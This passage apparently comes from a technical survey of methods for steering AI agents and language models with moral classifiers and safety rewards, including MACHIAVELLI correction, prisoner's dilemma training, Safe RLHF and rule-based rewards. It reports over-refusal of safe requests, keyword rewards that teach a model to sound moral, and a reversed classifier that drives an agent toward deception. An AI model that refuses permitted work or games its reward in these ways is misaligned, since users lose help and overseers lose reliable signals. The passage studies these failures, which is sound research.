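### Classifiers that raise many false alarms

The classifiers are fine-tuned copies of ModernBERT, a faster successor to BERT. Mujtaba and colleagues trained them on games outside the test set, using equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and discarded examples that the annotators disagreed on. On the test games, the classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy and 89.6% recall, meaning they found about nine in ten of the options that had the attribute.

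Accuracy overstates how well the classifiers perform because positive examples are rare. The killing data have only about a hundred positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones, so a program that never predicted killing would be right more than 99% of the time. The average F1 score was only 24.4%. For killing, recall was 94.2% and F1 was 20.3%, which implies a precision of about 11%, meaning that roughly one in nine options the classifier flags involves a killing. The implied precision for unfairness is a little over 1%.

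Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms in order to miss few violations. The false alarms also matter less than one would expect from these figures, because a battle scene that raises the killing score of every option equally doesn't change the policy. *Just Ask Jev* likewise found that its detector ranked options best when it rated how bad each one was and took the difference. The more relevant measure would be how often a classifier correctly ranks the options within a scene, which Mujtaba and colleagues don't report.

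Some of the information a classifier needs isn't in the scene. Dorn and colleagues note that an agent can make a promise at step 3 and break it at step 30. A classifier given only the later scene may be unable to detect the broken promise.

### What the correction achieved

Each agent played each of the ten games ten times. The deception and killing scores below at α = 0.5 and α = 1 come from separate agents that each avoided only the attribute being scored. Total violations and power are averages over such single-attribute agents. The oracle picks options using the true labels.

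| Agent | Points | Total violations | Deception | Killing | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7% | 162 | 142 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 98 | 102 | 106 |
| Test-time correction, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 | 79 | 101 | 96 |
| Test-time correction, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 | 65 | 50 | 88 |
| Oracle | 13.1% | 82 | 34 | 30 | 89 |

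Mujtaba and colleagues correctly emphasise that α = 0.5 lowers the violation score by 62 and the power score by 67, and that their method produces better behaviour than the conscience. But the conscience had already lowered violations by 56 while keeping 93% of the trained agent's points, whereas the test-time agent kept 53%. Since a random player earns 12% of the available points, the test-time agent retained little of the trained agent's skill. On these figures, the conscience is the better choice unless retraining is impossible.

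The test-time classifiers also had an advantage because they were trained on MACHIAVELLI's own labels, whereas the conscience's immorality classifier was trained on ETHICS. Even so, they missed violations that the oracle caught. At α = 1, the killing classifier achieved 71% of the oracle's reduction relative to random play, the deception classifier 54% and the unfairness classifier only 13%.

The results vary greatly between games. The trained agent's killing score has a standard deviation of 190 around its mean of 162. Most of the reductions at α = 0.5 and α = 1 were still statistically significant, but those for money, stealing, spying and trespassing were not. The figures for physical harm are unreliable, because the main results give 85 at α = 0.5 and the significance tests give 104.

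### How much of the improvement comes from randomness?

Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the classifiers to push the agent toward violations. Comparing the results with those from the original classifiers separates the effect of the moral signal from the effect of mixing in a second policy.

| α | Points, avoiding violations | Total violations, avoiding | Points, seeking violations | Total violations, seeking |
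|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7% | 162 | 29.7% | 162 |
| 0.2 | 19.2% | 106 | 19.3% | 108 |
| 0.4 | 16.7% | 102 | 17.1% | 109 |
| 0.6 | 14.9% | 99 | 15.6% | 110 |
| 0.8 | 13.0% | 96 | 14.4% | 110 |

At α = 0.2, pushing the agent toward violations reduced its total violations by a third, almost as much as pushing it away from them. Because violations fell in both cases, the moral content of the classifiers can't explain the drop. Mujtaba and colleagues say only that the increase in violations is "less pronounced" for this agent, but the total fell.

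The most likely cause is that the mixture makes the agent play more randomly. In a scene with no moral content, the classifier gives every option a similar logit, so its policy is close to choosing at random. Suppose an achievement takes ten correct choices in a row, each from three options, and the trained agent always makes them. If the classifier guesses on a fifth of the choices, the agent completes the sequence only 24% of the time. It therefore earns fewer points on average, and also commits fewer of the violations that lead to them. Sampling may also contribute to the change. If the original agent always took its highest-valued option, drawing from a softmax would itself add randomness.

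The results of adding the correction to the agent with a conscience support the same conclusion. At α = 0.2, that agent's points fell from 27.7% to 18.3%, while its violation score improved by less than 2. Mujtaba and colleagues don't report a control that mixes the trained policy with uniformly random choices, which would measure this effect directly. Leaving the policy alone whenever the classifier scores the options similarly would probably prevent much of the loss in points.

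The classifiers affect the attribute they target. At α = 0.8, the deception score was 71 when the agent avoided deception and 159 when it sought it. For killing, the scores were 74 and 144. Differences like these are the evidence for the method. The drop of 62 in total violations greatly overstates the moral signal's contribution.

### Less killing, more lying

The effect on the total is small partly because avoiding one violation can lead to another. Mujtaba and colleagues calculated how the scores varied with one another as they steered agents by different attributes. Killing, physical harm, non-physical harm, stealing and the measures of power tended to rise and fall together. Deception and spying moved in the opposite direction from killing and harm. The games often offer deception as the milder alternative, so an agent that avoids killing a guard may have to lie to him.

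This also helps explain why the oracle, with perfect labels for the attribute it avoids, still had an average total of 82. Steering away from two attributes at once at α = 0.5 gave an average total of 97, compared with 100 for one attribute, and the agent earned 14.1% of the points. Whether replacing a killing with a lie is an improvement depends on how much worse killing is, and a total that weights every violation equally can't show this.

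### Correcting an agent without retraining it

Training an agent on a single game takes several hours, and changing the strength of its conscience means retraining it. With test-time correction, a designer can change α or switch to a different attribute between choices, and the same classifiers work in games they haven't seen. This is useful when the agent takes a lot of compute to train or when its users disagree about which violations matter.

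However, the agent's own preferences stay the same, as with policy shaping in Jiminy Cricket. It may spend twenty steps moving toward the guard before the classifier discourages the killing, and removing the classifier restores its original behavior. The conscience has the same weakness if its penalty affects only the choice of action.

The classifier must also run on every option at every step. With fifteen attributes and four options per scene, a playthrough of a hundred choices takes 6,000 classifications. Whoever controls the software can reverse the correction as easily as strengthen it. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed it on the agent trained with a conscience, its deception score rose from 98 to 162 at α = 0.8, above the 142 of the agent trained without one.

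## Moral rewards for language models that choose the actions themselves

When an agent still misbehaves after training with a normative classifier, it is often unclear whether the classifier or the training caused the problem. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) rules out classifier error by using a written rule instead, in a game simple enough that a program can apply the rule without error. The agent is a single language model that reads the situation and writes its own move.

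### The prisoner's dilemma and four rewards

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the agent's points first and the opponent's second.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the opponent does, defecting earns the agent one more point and lowers the opponent's score by three. If both players therefore defect, each gets 1 point, compared with 3 if both cooperate. In the iterated version, the same players meet repeatedly, so each can respond to the other's previous move.

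Tennant and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on four rewards. The game reward is the agent's own points, and the utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. The deontological reward enforces a norm against defecting on an opponent who cooperated in the previous round:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} -\xi & \text{if the agent defects at } t \text{ and the opponent cooperated at } t-1 \\ 0 & \text{for any other legal move} \end{cases}$$

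They set $\xi$ to 3. The last reward adds this penalty to the agent's own points. Any answer that isn't a legal move gets −6 under all four rewards.

Suppose the opponent cooperated in the previous round. The current round then has these rewards:

| Agent's move | Opponent's move | Game | Deontological | Utilitarian | Game + deontological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
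| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |

The utilitarian reward favours cooperation by 2 points whatever the opponent does. The combined reward also favours cooperation here, because the penalty of 3 outweighs the extra point for defecting. If the opponent had defected in the previous round, the penalty would not apply, and the combined reward would favour defection by 1 point. An agent that maximises the combined reward one round at a time should therefore copy the opponent's last move.

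### What the model learned

Tennant and colleagues used Gemma2-2b-it, a small, open, instruction-following model from Google. They trained about 5% of its parameters with PPO for 1,000 episodes and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The main opponent was tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's previous move. Each episode against it lasted five rounds. In other runs, two copies of the model trained against each other.

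The prompt contains the payoff table and the moves from the previous round, but not the name of the game. The moves are labeled "action1" and "action2" so that the model can't rely on what textbooks say about the prisoner's dilemma. Even in the runs with a moral reward, the model is asked which action would achieve the highest possible score, so the moral training had to overcome a prompt that encourages selfish play.

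When rewarded for its own points, the model learned to defect almost every time. Tennant and colleagues describe this as a classic equilibrium, but it's a poor strategy against a tit-for-tat opponent, where a constant defector gets 1 point a round after the first and a constant cooperator gets 3. The model probably learned from each round's points separately, and in a single round defecting always earns more points than cooperating.

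The deontological reward soon produced a model that almost never defected against a cooperator. It also tended to cooperate after a defection, although its reward did not encourage this. The utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation with a tit-for-tat opponent. With the combined reward, the model cooperated about half the time and still avoided defecting against a cooperator, which fits the prediction from the table. When two copies trained together, those with the utilitarian or combined reward defected slightly more.

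Tennant and colleagues also rewarded a model for its own points for 500 episodes, then switched to one of two moral rewards for another 500. The model partly unlearned its selfish strategy but ended up less cooperative than models given a moral reward throughout. Those models had twice as many episodes of moral training, so the difference doesn't show that selfish training has a permanent effect. Switching to the utilitarian reward gave less stable results than switching to the other moral reward, with large differences between runs.

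### Where the training failed to transfer

Tennant and colleagues tested whether what the models had learned applied beyond one game by having them play four others against an opponent that moved at random. The researchers renamed the moves "action3" and "action4".

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the opponent defects | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
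| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Defective Coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

The measure was moral regret, the difference between the highest moral reward available and the moral reward the agent received. The deontological model had very little regret in any of the games. But this test is easy to pass, because a player who always cooperates never defects against a cooperator. The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time and did just as well.

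The same habit fails by the utilitarian standard in Defective Coordination. Against a random opponent, cooperating produces an average total of 1 point and defecting produces 4. The utilitarian model cooperated anyway, so it had learned to cooperate, which maximised the total in the game it was trained on, rather than to maximise the total itself.

The models may have learned something narrower than cooperation. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of action1 and action2, the selfish model looked very moral and the moral models looked worse, because each kept choosing the word it had learned to choose. New names remove that cue, but in the main tests the cooperative move still came first in the payoff table and had the lower number. When both the rows and the columns were reversed, the selfish model cooperated more than the moral ones. Tennant and colleagues accept that the models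 may have learned something about the order of the moves. In a prompt about two flatmates and a dirty flat, with no payoffs, the models' choices were closer to random, though the moral models still tended to choose cleaning.

Optimisation also failed in about one in six early runs because the model never wrote a legal move. Every answer earned −6, so training had no better answer to reinforce. Tennant and colleagues left these runs out of their results. They tried several move names, payoff scales and penalties for illegal answers, and kept the combination that trained most stably.

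These difficulties are problems of optimisation and generalisation. There was no classifier to make mistakes, so a better moral model would not have solved them. An exact reward signal is also not available in every setting. The utilitarian reward requires both players' payoffs. The deontological reward requires only a memory of the opponent's last move, but somebody still has to define what counts as defecting, which is easy in a game with two moves and much harder in a text adventure.

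### Computing the right answer in advance

If a designer can write down an agent's preferences exactly, it may be possible to train the agent without the trial and error of reinforcement learning. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, calculated the best strategy for each of several hundred games and used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o to imitate the answers.

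They used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move. The agent is equally likely to have either role, so its strategy $x$ has three parts: what to do when moving first, how to reply to cooperation and how to reply to defection. A self-interested agent, or *homo economicus*, maximises $\pi(x, \hat y)$, the points it expects if the opponent plays as it believes, written $\hat y$. The partly moral agent, *homo moralis*, also considers what would happen if the opponent used the same strategy:

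$$U(x) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,\hat y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

The second term comes from Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Lu and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.5, which weights the two terms equally.

In one of their training examples, mutual cooperation pays 81 points each and mutual defection 38. If only one player defects, he gets 90 and the other 34. The agent believes, on the basis of an experiment with 112 people, that opponents cooperate 33% of the time when they move first, 28% in reply to cooperation and 11% in reply to defection. Both kinds of agent should cooperate when moving first and defect in reply to defection. They differ in how they should reply to cooperation:

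| Reply to cooperation | Expected points against people | Average if both players did the same | Utility at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |
| Defect | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |

A selfish agent gains about 1.5 points by betraying a cooperator, so its model learns to choose betrayal. The moral agent's model learns to cooperate in return, because the world would be 19 points worse if everyone betrayed cooperators. Each agent had 400 training examples, each containing both the calculation and the answer.

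Before this training, GPT-4o repaid cooperation 98% of the time and hardly responded to the payoffs. Afterwards, the selfish model never repaid it, and the moral model did so 89% of the time. In one game, mutual cooperation gives each player only 45, while betrayal gives the betrayer 90 and the other player 10, an average of 50. A rule of betraying cooperators would leave everyone slightly better off in this game, and the moral model repaid cooperation only 32% of the time. It always repaid cooperation when mutual cooperation gave each player 55. A model that had only learned to cooperate would not have responded to this difference, so this is better evidence of a learned trade-off than Tennant and colleagues' transfer tests.

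The preferences were less reliable elsewhere. The selfish model always cooperated when it moved first, even where its stated beliefs made this a mistake. Lu and colleagues suspect this came from their choice of training examples, many of which rewarded cooperating first. They also tested the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. In the most unequal version, the selfish model rejected the offer every time, even though accepting would have earned it 15 points and rejecting earned it 10.

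Lu and colleagues then estimated $\kappa$ from the models' choices across all three kinds of game. The moral model's estimate was 0.41, fairly close to the intended 0.5. The selfish model's should have been 0 but was 0.17, up from 0.05 for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that the data may identify $\kappa$ poorly when an agent expects others to behave much as it does.

Outside such games, the models rated how willing they would be to buy a self-driving car that sacrifices its passengers to save more pedestrians. The selfish model's average rating fell from 87.5 out of 100 with a co-worker on board to 20 with a family member. The moral model's ratings were 67 and 66, as expected from an agent that treats everyone alike. But GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave 71 and 66, so the fine-tuning may account for little of this consistency.

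Imitation avoids some of the trouble that Tennant and colleagues had, because the model starts from correct answers and doesn't have to find a legal move by chance. However, someone has to compute those answers first. That is feasible here because a strategy consists of three yes-or-no choices, so there are only eight to compare, but nobody could do the same for *Zork I*.

### Dilemmas without payoffs

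Most moral choices have no payoff table. In *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026), the model reads a dilemma in ordinary prose, reasons about it and picks one of two actions. The aim is for it to follow a chosen ethical theory, including in situations it hasn't seen.

The 680 dilemmas come from the part of an existing collection, MoralChoice, on which human annotators disagreed. An and Du chose three ethical theories: utilitarianism, which is based on producing the most good; deontology, based on the agent's obligations; and virtue ethics, based on what a person of good character would do. For each theory, they prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to reason from the theory's principles and choose an action. Unlike a sum of payoffs, these verdicts depend on the model's interpretation of the theory, which can be wrong.

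In most of the dilemmas, all three theories favour the same action. An and Du kept the 171 on which the theories differ, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing. One dilemma concerns a wounded enemy soldier who can't fight now but soon will. The utilitarian label is to kill him, while the label under the other two theories is to refuse.

They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a Chinese company Alibaba's model with 4 billion weights, for each theory. A short round of supervised training first taught the model to write out its reasoning, using examples from all three theories. GRPO followed for 150 steps, with four answers to each prompt. The reward has two parts. The first depends on the decision:

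$$R_{\text{align}} = \begin{cases} +3 & \text{if the action matches the theory's label} \\ -1 & \text{if it doesn't} \\ -3 & \text{if the decision is unclear} \end{cases}$$

The second part adds 0.3 for each word in the reasoning that appears on a list for the chosen theory, up to 2. Seven listed words are enough to reach the maximum.

At test time, An and Du prompt the model only for the most appropriate action, without mentioning any theory. They calculate how often the model's choices match each theory's labels, then apply a softmax to the three rates so that the resulting scores add up to 1.

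| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian labels | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological labels | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
| Trained on virtue labels | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The softmax divides each rate by a temperature $\tau$, and a low temperature magnifies small differences, so the utilitarian score of 0.964 doesn't mean that the model took the utilitarian action 96% of the time. At $\tau = 1$, no score could exceed 0.576, so $\tau$ must have been lower. If $\tau$ was 0.1, for example, the utilitarian model matched utilitarian labels about 38 percentage points more often than virtue labels. The original model's preference for virtue ethics would then be a lead of about 10 points, or five dilemmas out of 50.

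These are also each model's best scores during training, measured on the test dilemmas themselves, so they are somewhat inflated. This matters most for the deontological model, whose score peaked halfway through training and then fell. The virtue model's score declined from the start. An and Du attribute this decline to the original model's existing preference for virtue ethics, but that can't fully explain it, because a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement.

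### Rewarding the stated reasons

When all four answers choose the same action, the decision reward scores them equally and GRPO has nothing to learn from, but counting keywords usually still gives them different scores. In principle, a reward for reasoning could also teach the model why the utilitarian kills the soldier, which should carry over to new dilemmas better than a list of verdicts.

However, matching keywords is a crude test of reasoning. If "duty" is on the deontological list, a model earns the same 0.3 for writing "my duty is to spare him" as for writing "duty is irrelevant here". One objection is that the reward teaches a model to sound like a deontologist. An and Du reply that the keywords can't outweigh the decision. A wrong decision with the full keyword bonus earns 1, while a correct one with no keywords earns 3.

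This holds when a group contains both decisions. Suppose instead that all four answers choose the wrong action, three with no keywords and one with seven. Their rewards are −1, −1, −1 and +1, and GRPO's usual formula gives them advantages of about −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. Training then reinforces a wrong decision because of the vocabulary in the answer. Vocabulary is also the only thing that separates the answers when all four are correct. Groups with only one decision probably become more common as the model settles on its decisions.

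The best evidence against the objection is that the utilitarian and deontological models changed their decisions on unseen dilemmas, under a prompt that didn't mention the theories, so they had learned more than a way of talking. An and Du report no run without the keyword reward, so it is unknown whether that reward contributed to the change. The virtue model also had a keyword reward, but its decisions didn't improve.

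De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind provide more direct evidence on moral wording. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, they rewarded arguments without labelling any decision as correct. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to check that no single course of action could satisfy both duties. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma, then acted as its own judge by comparing their quality in pairs. This method separates strong arguments from weak ones far better than a word count, and the judge agreed reasonably well with human ratings of arguments.

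After training, the model's responses sounded more decisive. They used words such as "must" and "should" much more often, and "because" and "even if" less often. Its answers were also more consistent. On the ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas, reversing the order of the two options changed the original model's answer in 14.3% of cases and the trained model's answer in 6.6%.

Its judgment did not improve to match. When the researchers presented everyday quarrels from each side in turn, the model agreed with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%). It accepted a user's slanted description of a situation slightly more often. It picked the correct moral for fables 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%.

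An and Du's reward might avoid this outcome because it also scores the decision, whereas De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues scored only the argument. But their result shows that training with even a fairly good judge of arguments can make a model sound more certain without improving its judgment. An and Du suggest replacing the keywords with a learned evaluator, like the reward models used for chat systems. Such an evaluator would recognize that "duty is irrelevant here" dismisses duty, but it could still reward confident prose over sound judgment.

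## Learned ethics and safety rewards in chat models

Developers usually train chat models with learned evaluators of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The chat model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people judged helpfulness, this score corresponds to the points in a game, and a second learned signal for safety corresponds to the normative classifier. Unlike game points, which are exact, both of these signals are learned and can be wrong.

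### A cost model with a limit

Clear instructions for a burglary are helpful to the person who asked for them, but they are also harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

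The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model $C$, which gives higher numbers to more harmful answers. The workers also labelled each answer safe or harmful. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, the cost model minimises

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_w C(y_w)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_l C(y_l)\bigr).$$

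Here $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term depends only on the difference between the two costs, so costs of 5 and 3 satisfy it as well as costs of 1 and −1. The other two terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so the cost model also works as a classifier. In the first round of training, the model put 95.6% of test answers on the correct side of zero but ranked only 74.5% of pairs correctly.

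The chat model then has to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit:

$$\max_\theta\ J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le 0,$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the average cost plus a constant $d$. With $d = 3$, the average cost must be −3 or lower. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every answer, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee one. An average allows exceptions: nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 10 average −3.5, which is within the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit.

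To enforce the limit, Dai and colleagues subtract the cost from the reward with a weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjust the weight during training:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

Updating the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive. In the third round, $\lambda$ started at 1, with $\alpha = 0.04$ and $d = 3$. Suppose the average cost is −1, above the limit of −3, so $J_C = 2$. Then $\ln\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.08 and $\lambda$ to 1.083. If the average cost then falls to −4, $J_C$ is −1, $\ln\lambda$ drops to $0.08 - 0.04 \times 1.083 \approx 0.037$, and $\lambda$ falls to 1.037. The weight on safety therefore rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once it complies.

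This addresses the problem of the post-office clerk, whose behaviour could flip after a small change in a fixed weight. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adaptive weight in comparisons judged by GPT-4. The designer still has to choose $d$, and because the scale is arbitrary, a limit of −3 doesn't translate into a particular rate of harmful answers.

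They also tried using an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost, but this reduced harm much less than the cost model did. A classifier only has to learn whether an answer is safe, so it may be poor at telling a bad answer from a slightly less bad one, and improving the chat model through training depends on that distinction.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the starting model's answers to the researchers' test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, was a small model from 2023 with little safety training, and the researchers added new adversarial prompts in the second and third rounds. The drop therefore reflects the whole procedure, not just the adaptive weight. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) later used the same update for models that handle images as well as text.

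### Grading one rule at a time

Dai and colleagues needed human rankings for every round. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced most of this labour with a language model that answers narrow questions. Each question is a proposition about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". The grader reads the prompt and the answer, and the method uses its probability of replying "yes" as a number $\phi_i$. The total reward is

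$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i.$$

Each type of request has about 20 such numbers. Mu and colleagues fit the weights $w_i$ to artificial examples that they can rank by rule. If someone asks for criminal advice, for instance, a polite refusal should rank above a preachy one, and both above an answer that complies. They try to make the better answer in each pair score at least 1 point higher.

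Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to an answer that explains how to commit the crime and 0.5 to a polite refusal. The fitted weights are 1.5 for "refuses" and −2 for "complies", and the grader gives 90% probability to the correct label for each answer. The refusal then scores $0.5 + 1.5 \times 0.9 = 1.85$, and the criminal advice scores $2.0 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2$. This is reward shaping by a weighted sum, with weights fitted to ranked examples rather than guessed.

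Mu and colleagues compared three models of about GPT-4's size. One was trained only for helpfulness, one was also trained on human safety rankings, and one was trained with the rule-based reward. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
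| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety rankings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based model clearly outperforms the one trained on human rankings, but its 1.3-point lead over the helpfulness-only model is only slightly larger than the standard error. The safety benefit is clearer on unsafe requests from real users. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, classified 85.7% of the helpfulness-only model's answers as safe, compared with 95.2% for the rule-based model and 98.8% for the one trained on human rankings. Using rules instead of human rankings therefore made the model slightly less safe but led to far fewer needless refusals. Some of the benefit came from training the rule-based model to imitate synthetic examples of ideal answers before reinforcement learning.

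Human labels can unintentionally cause over-refusal. Mu and colleagues' first model trained on human rankings refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the safe prompts in the training data came with a badly rated refusal, so the reward model never learned that refusing them was wrong. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's comparisons. The researchers had to add refusals by hand to obtain the model in the table. With rules, they could have penalised refusals of safe requests directly.

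### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

A refusal is a crude way to be safe. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 refused to explain how to set off a pyrotechnic charge when the request sounded malicious, yet gave full details when the same request sounded technical. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement that OpenAI used for GPT-5. One reward model scores how well an answer complies with the written safety policy, $s_i$, and another scores its helpfulness, $h_i$. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

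$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

A detailed answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.1 gets a reward of 0.09, and a bare refusal with helpfulness 0.1 and safety 1 gets 0.10. A general answer that omits the dangerous details might have helpfulness 0.6 and safety 1, and would get 0.60.

In 2021, Al Nahian and colleagues multiplied a task reward by a moral score, but their clerk agent earned nothing for kindness outside its task. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by broadening the task, so their helpfulness score also credits an answer that explains a refusal clearly or suggests a safe alternative. Neither of their scores can be negative, so multiplying two bad scores can't produce a good one.

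In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for a model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings are a partial check on OpenAI's own graders. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although those two models differ in much besides their safety training. In the controlled comparison, the new model did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one on openly malicious requests.

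The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplication, because the new method also changed the examples the model imitated before reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a similar aim of preferring answers that comply with policy and are more helpful, but gives no explicit formula for combining the two.

### Five ethical theories

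Safety policies cover only part of ethics. In the FLAIRS conference paper *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark. They also compared a small trained reward model with direct scoring by a language model, so their study seems like a good test of the two approaches.

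Google's Flan-T5-XL was first trained on 3,000 labelled scenarios, then with PPO using rewards from one of two sources. In the reward-model version, Gemini 1.5 Pro compared pairs of written moral justifications and picked the one that better fitted the theory. Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, learned to reproduce these choices and supplied the rewards. In the direct version, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS scored the justifications itself. The table shows how often Flan-T5-XL's moral choices matched the human labels.

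| Theory | Original model | After supervised training | PPO with small reward model | PPO with direct scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |
| Deontology | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Justice | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 57.0% |

Supervised training helped with every theory except deontology. The 96.9% figure for utilitarianism is misleading, since Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues found that an option's position in that part of the data reveals the correct answer. PPO then removed nearly all the gains. Every model ended within 1.6 points of the original, whichever reward it was trained with.

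Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues blame the decline on a mismatch between demanding reward models and a weak student model. Both kinds of reward gave low scores, between 0 and 0.3, even to good justifications, and the researchers suspect that generic answers scored better. Low scores alone can't explain the decline, because PPO compares each answer's reward with an estimate of the expected reward. Which answer scores higher matters more, and for two theories the ranking was usually wrong by the study's own labels. The small reward model preferred the answer labeled worse in 93.75% of the justice pairs and 71.1% of the virtue pairs. The researchers report these figures as accuracies, arguing that the "worse" answers were more detailed.

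Even the other accuracies, between 64% and 86%, are weak evidence of moral judgement. In every test pair, Gemini wrote the preferred answer and Meta's LLaMA-2 wrote the rejected one, so a reward model could score well by recognising Gemini's style. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the reward model's training pairs came from the training data or the test data, so the model may have seen some of the test scenarios before.

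The two rewards were very different but led to almost the same result, which is suspicious. The PPO setup may have been faulty, or the runs may have started from the original model by mistake and learned almost nothing. A run with random rewards would have helped distinguish these explanations. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues also don't report repeated PPO runs, so the small differences between the two methods are probably noise. The study provides almost no evidence on whether a small reward model or a direct judge works better, but it does show that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of the results of training with it.

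### Trained classifiers and language-model judges

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) provide a more useful comparison by training Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on several safety rewards. WildGuard is an open classifier trained to recognise unsafe answers. Jev is a commercial model that returns the probability of a "yes" to a fixed question, here whether an answer meaningfully helps someone cause harm. GPT-4o-mini is a general model prompted to give a verdict. The two figures in each cell are from separate runs.

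| Safety reward | Successful attacks | Refusals of borderline safe prompts | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% by definition |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 59.1%, 19.6% | 40.3%, 45.2% |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Jev's probability, with helpfulness reward | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
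| GPT-4o-mini's verdict | 6.0%, 7.7% | 29.7%, 31.5% | 25.3%, 33.1% |

All four rewards made attacks much less likely to succeed. The table doesn't establish which evaluator is best, because two runs of the same method often differ more than the methods do. It is clearer that models trained without a helpfulness reward lost to the original model in ordinary conversation, whichever evaluator had judged their safety.

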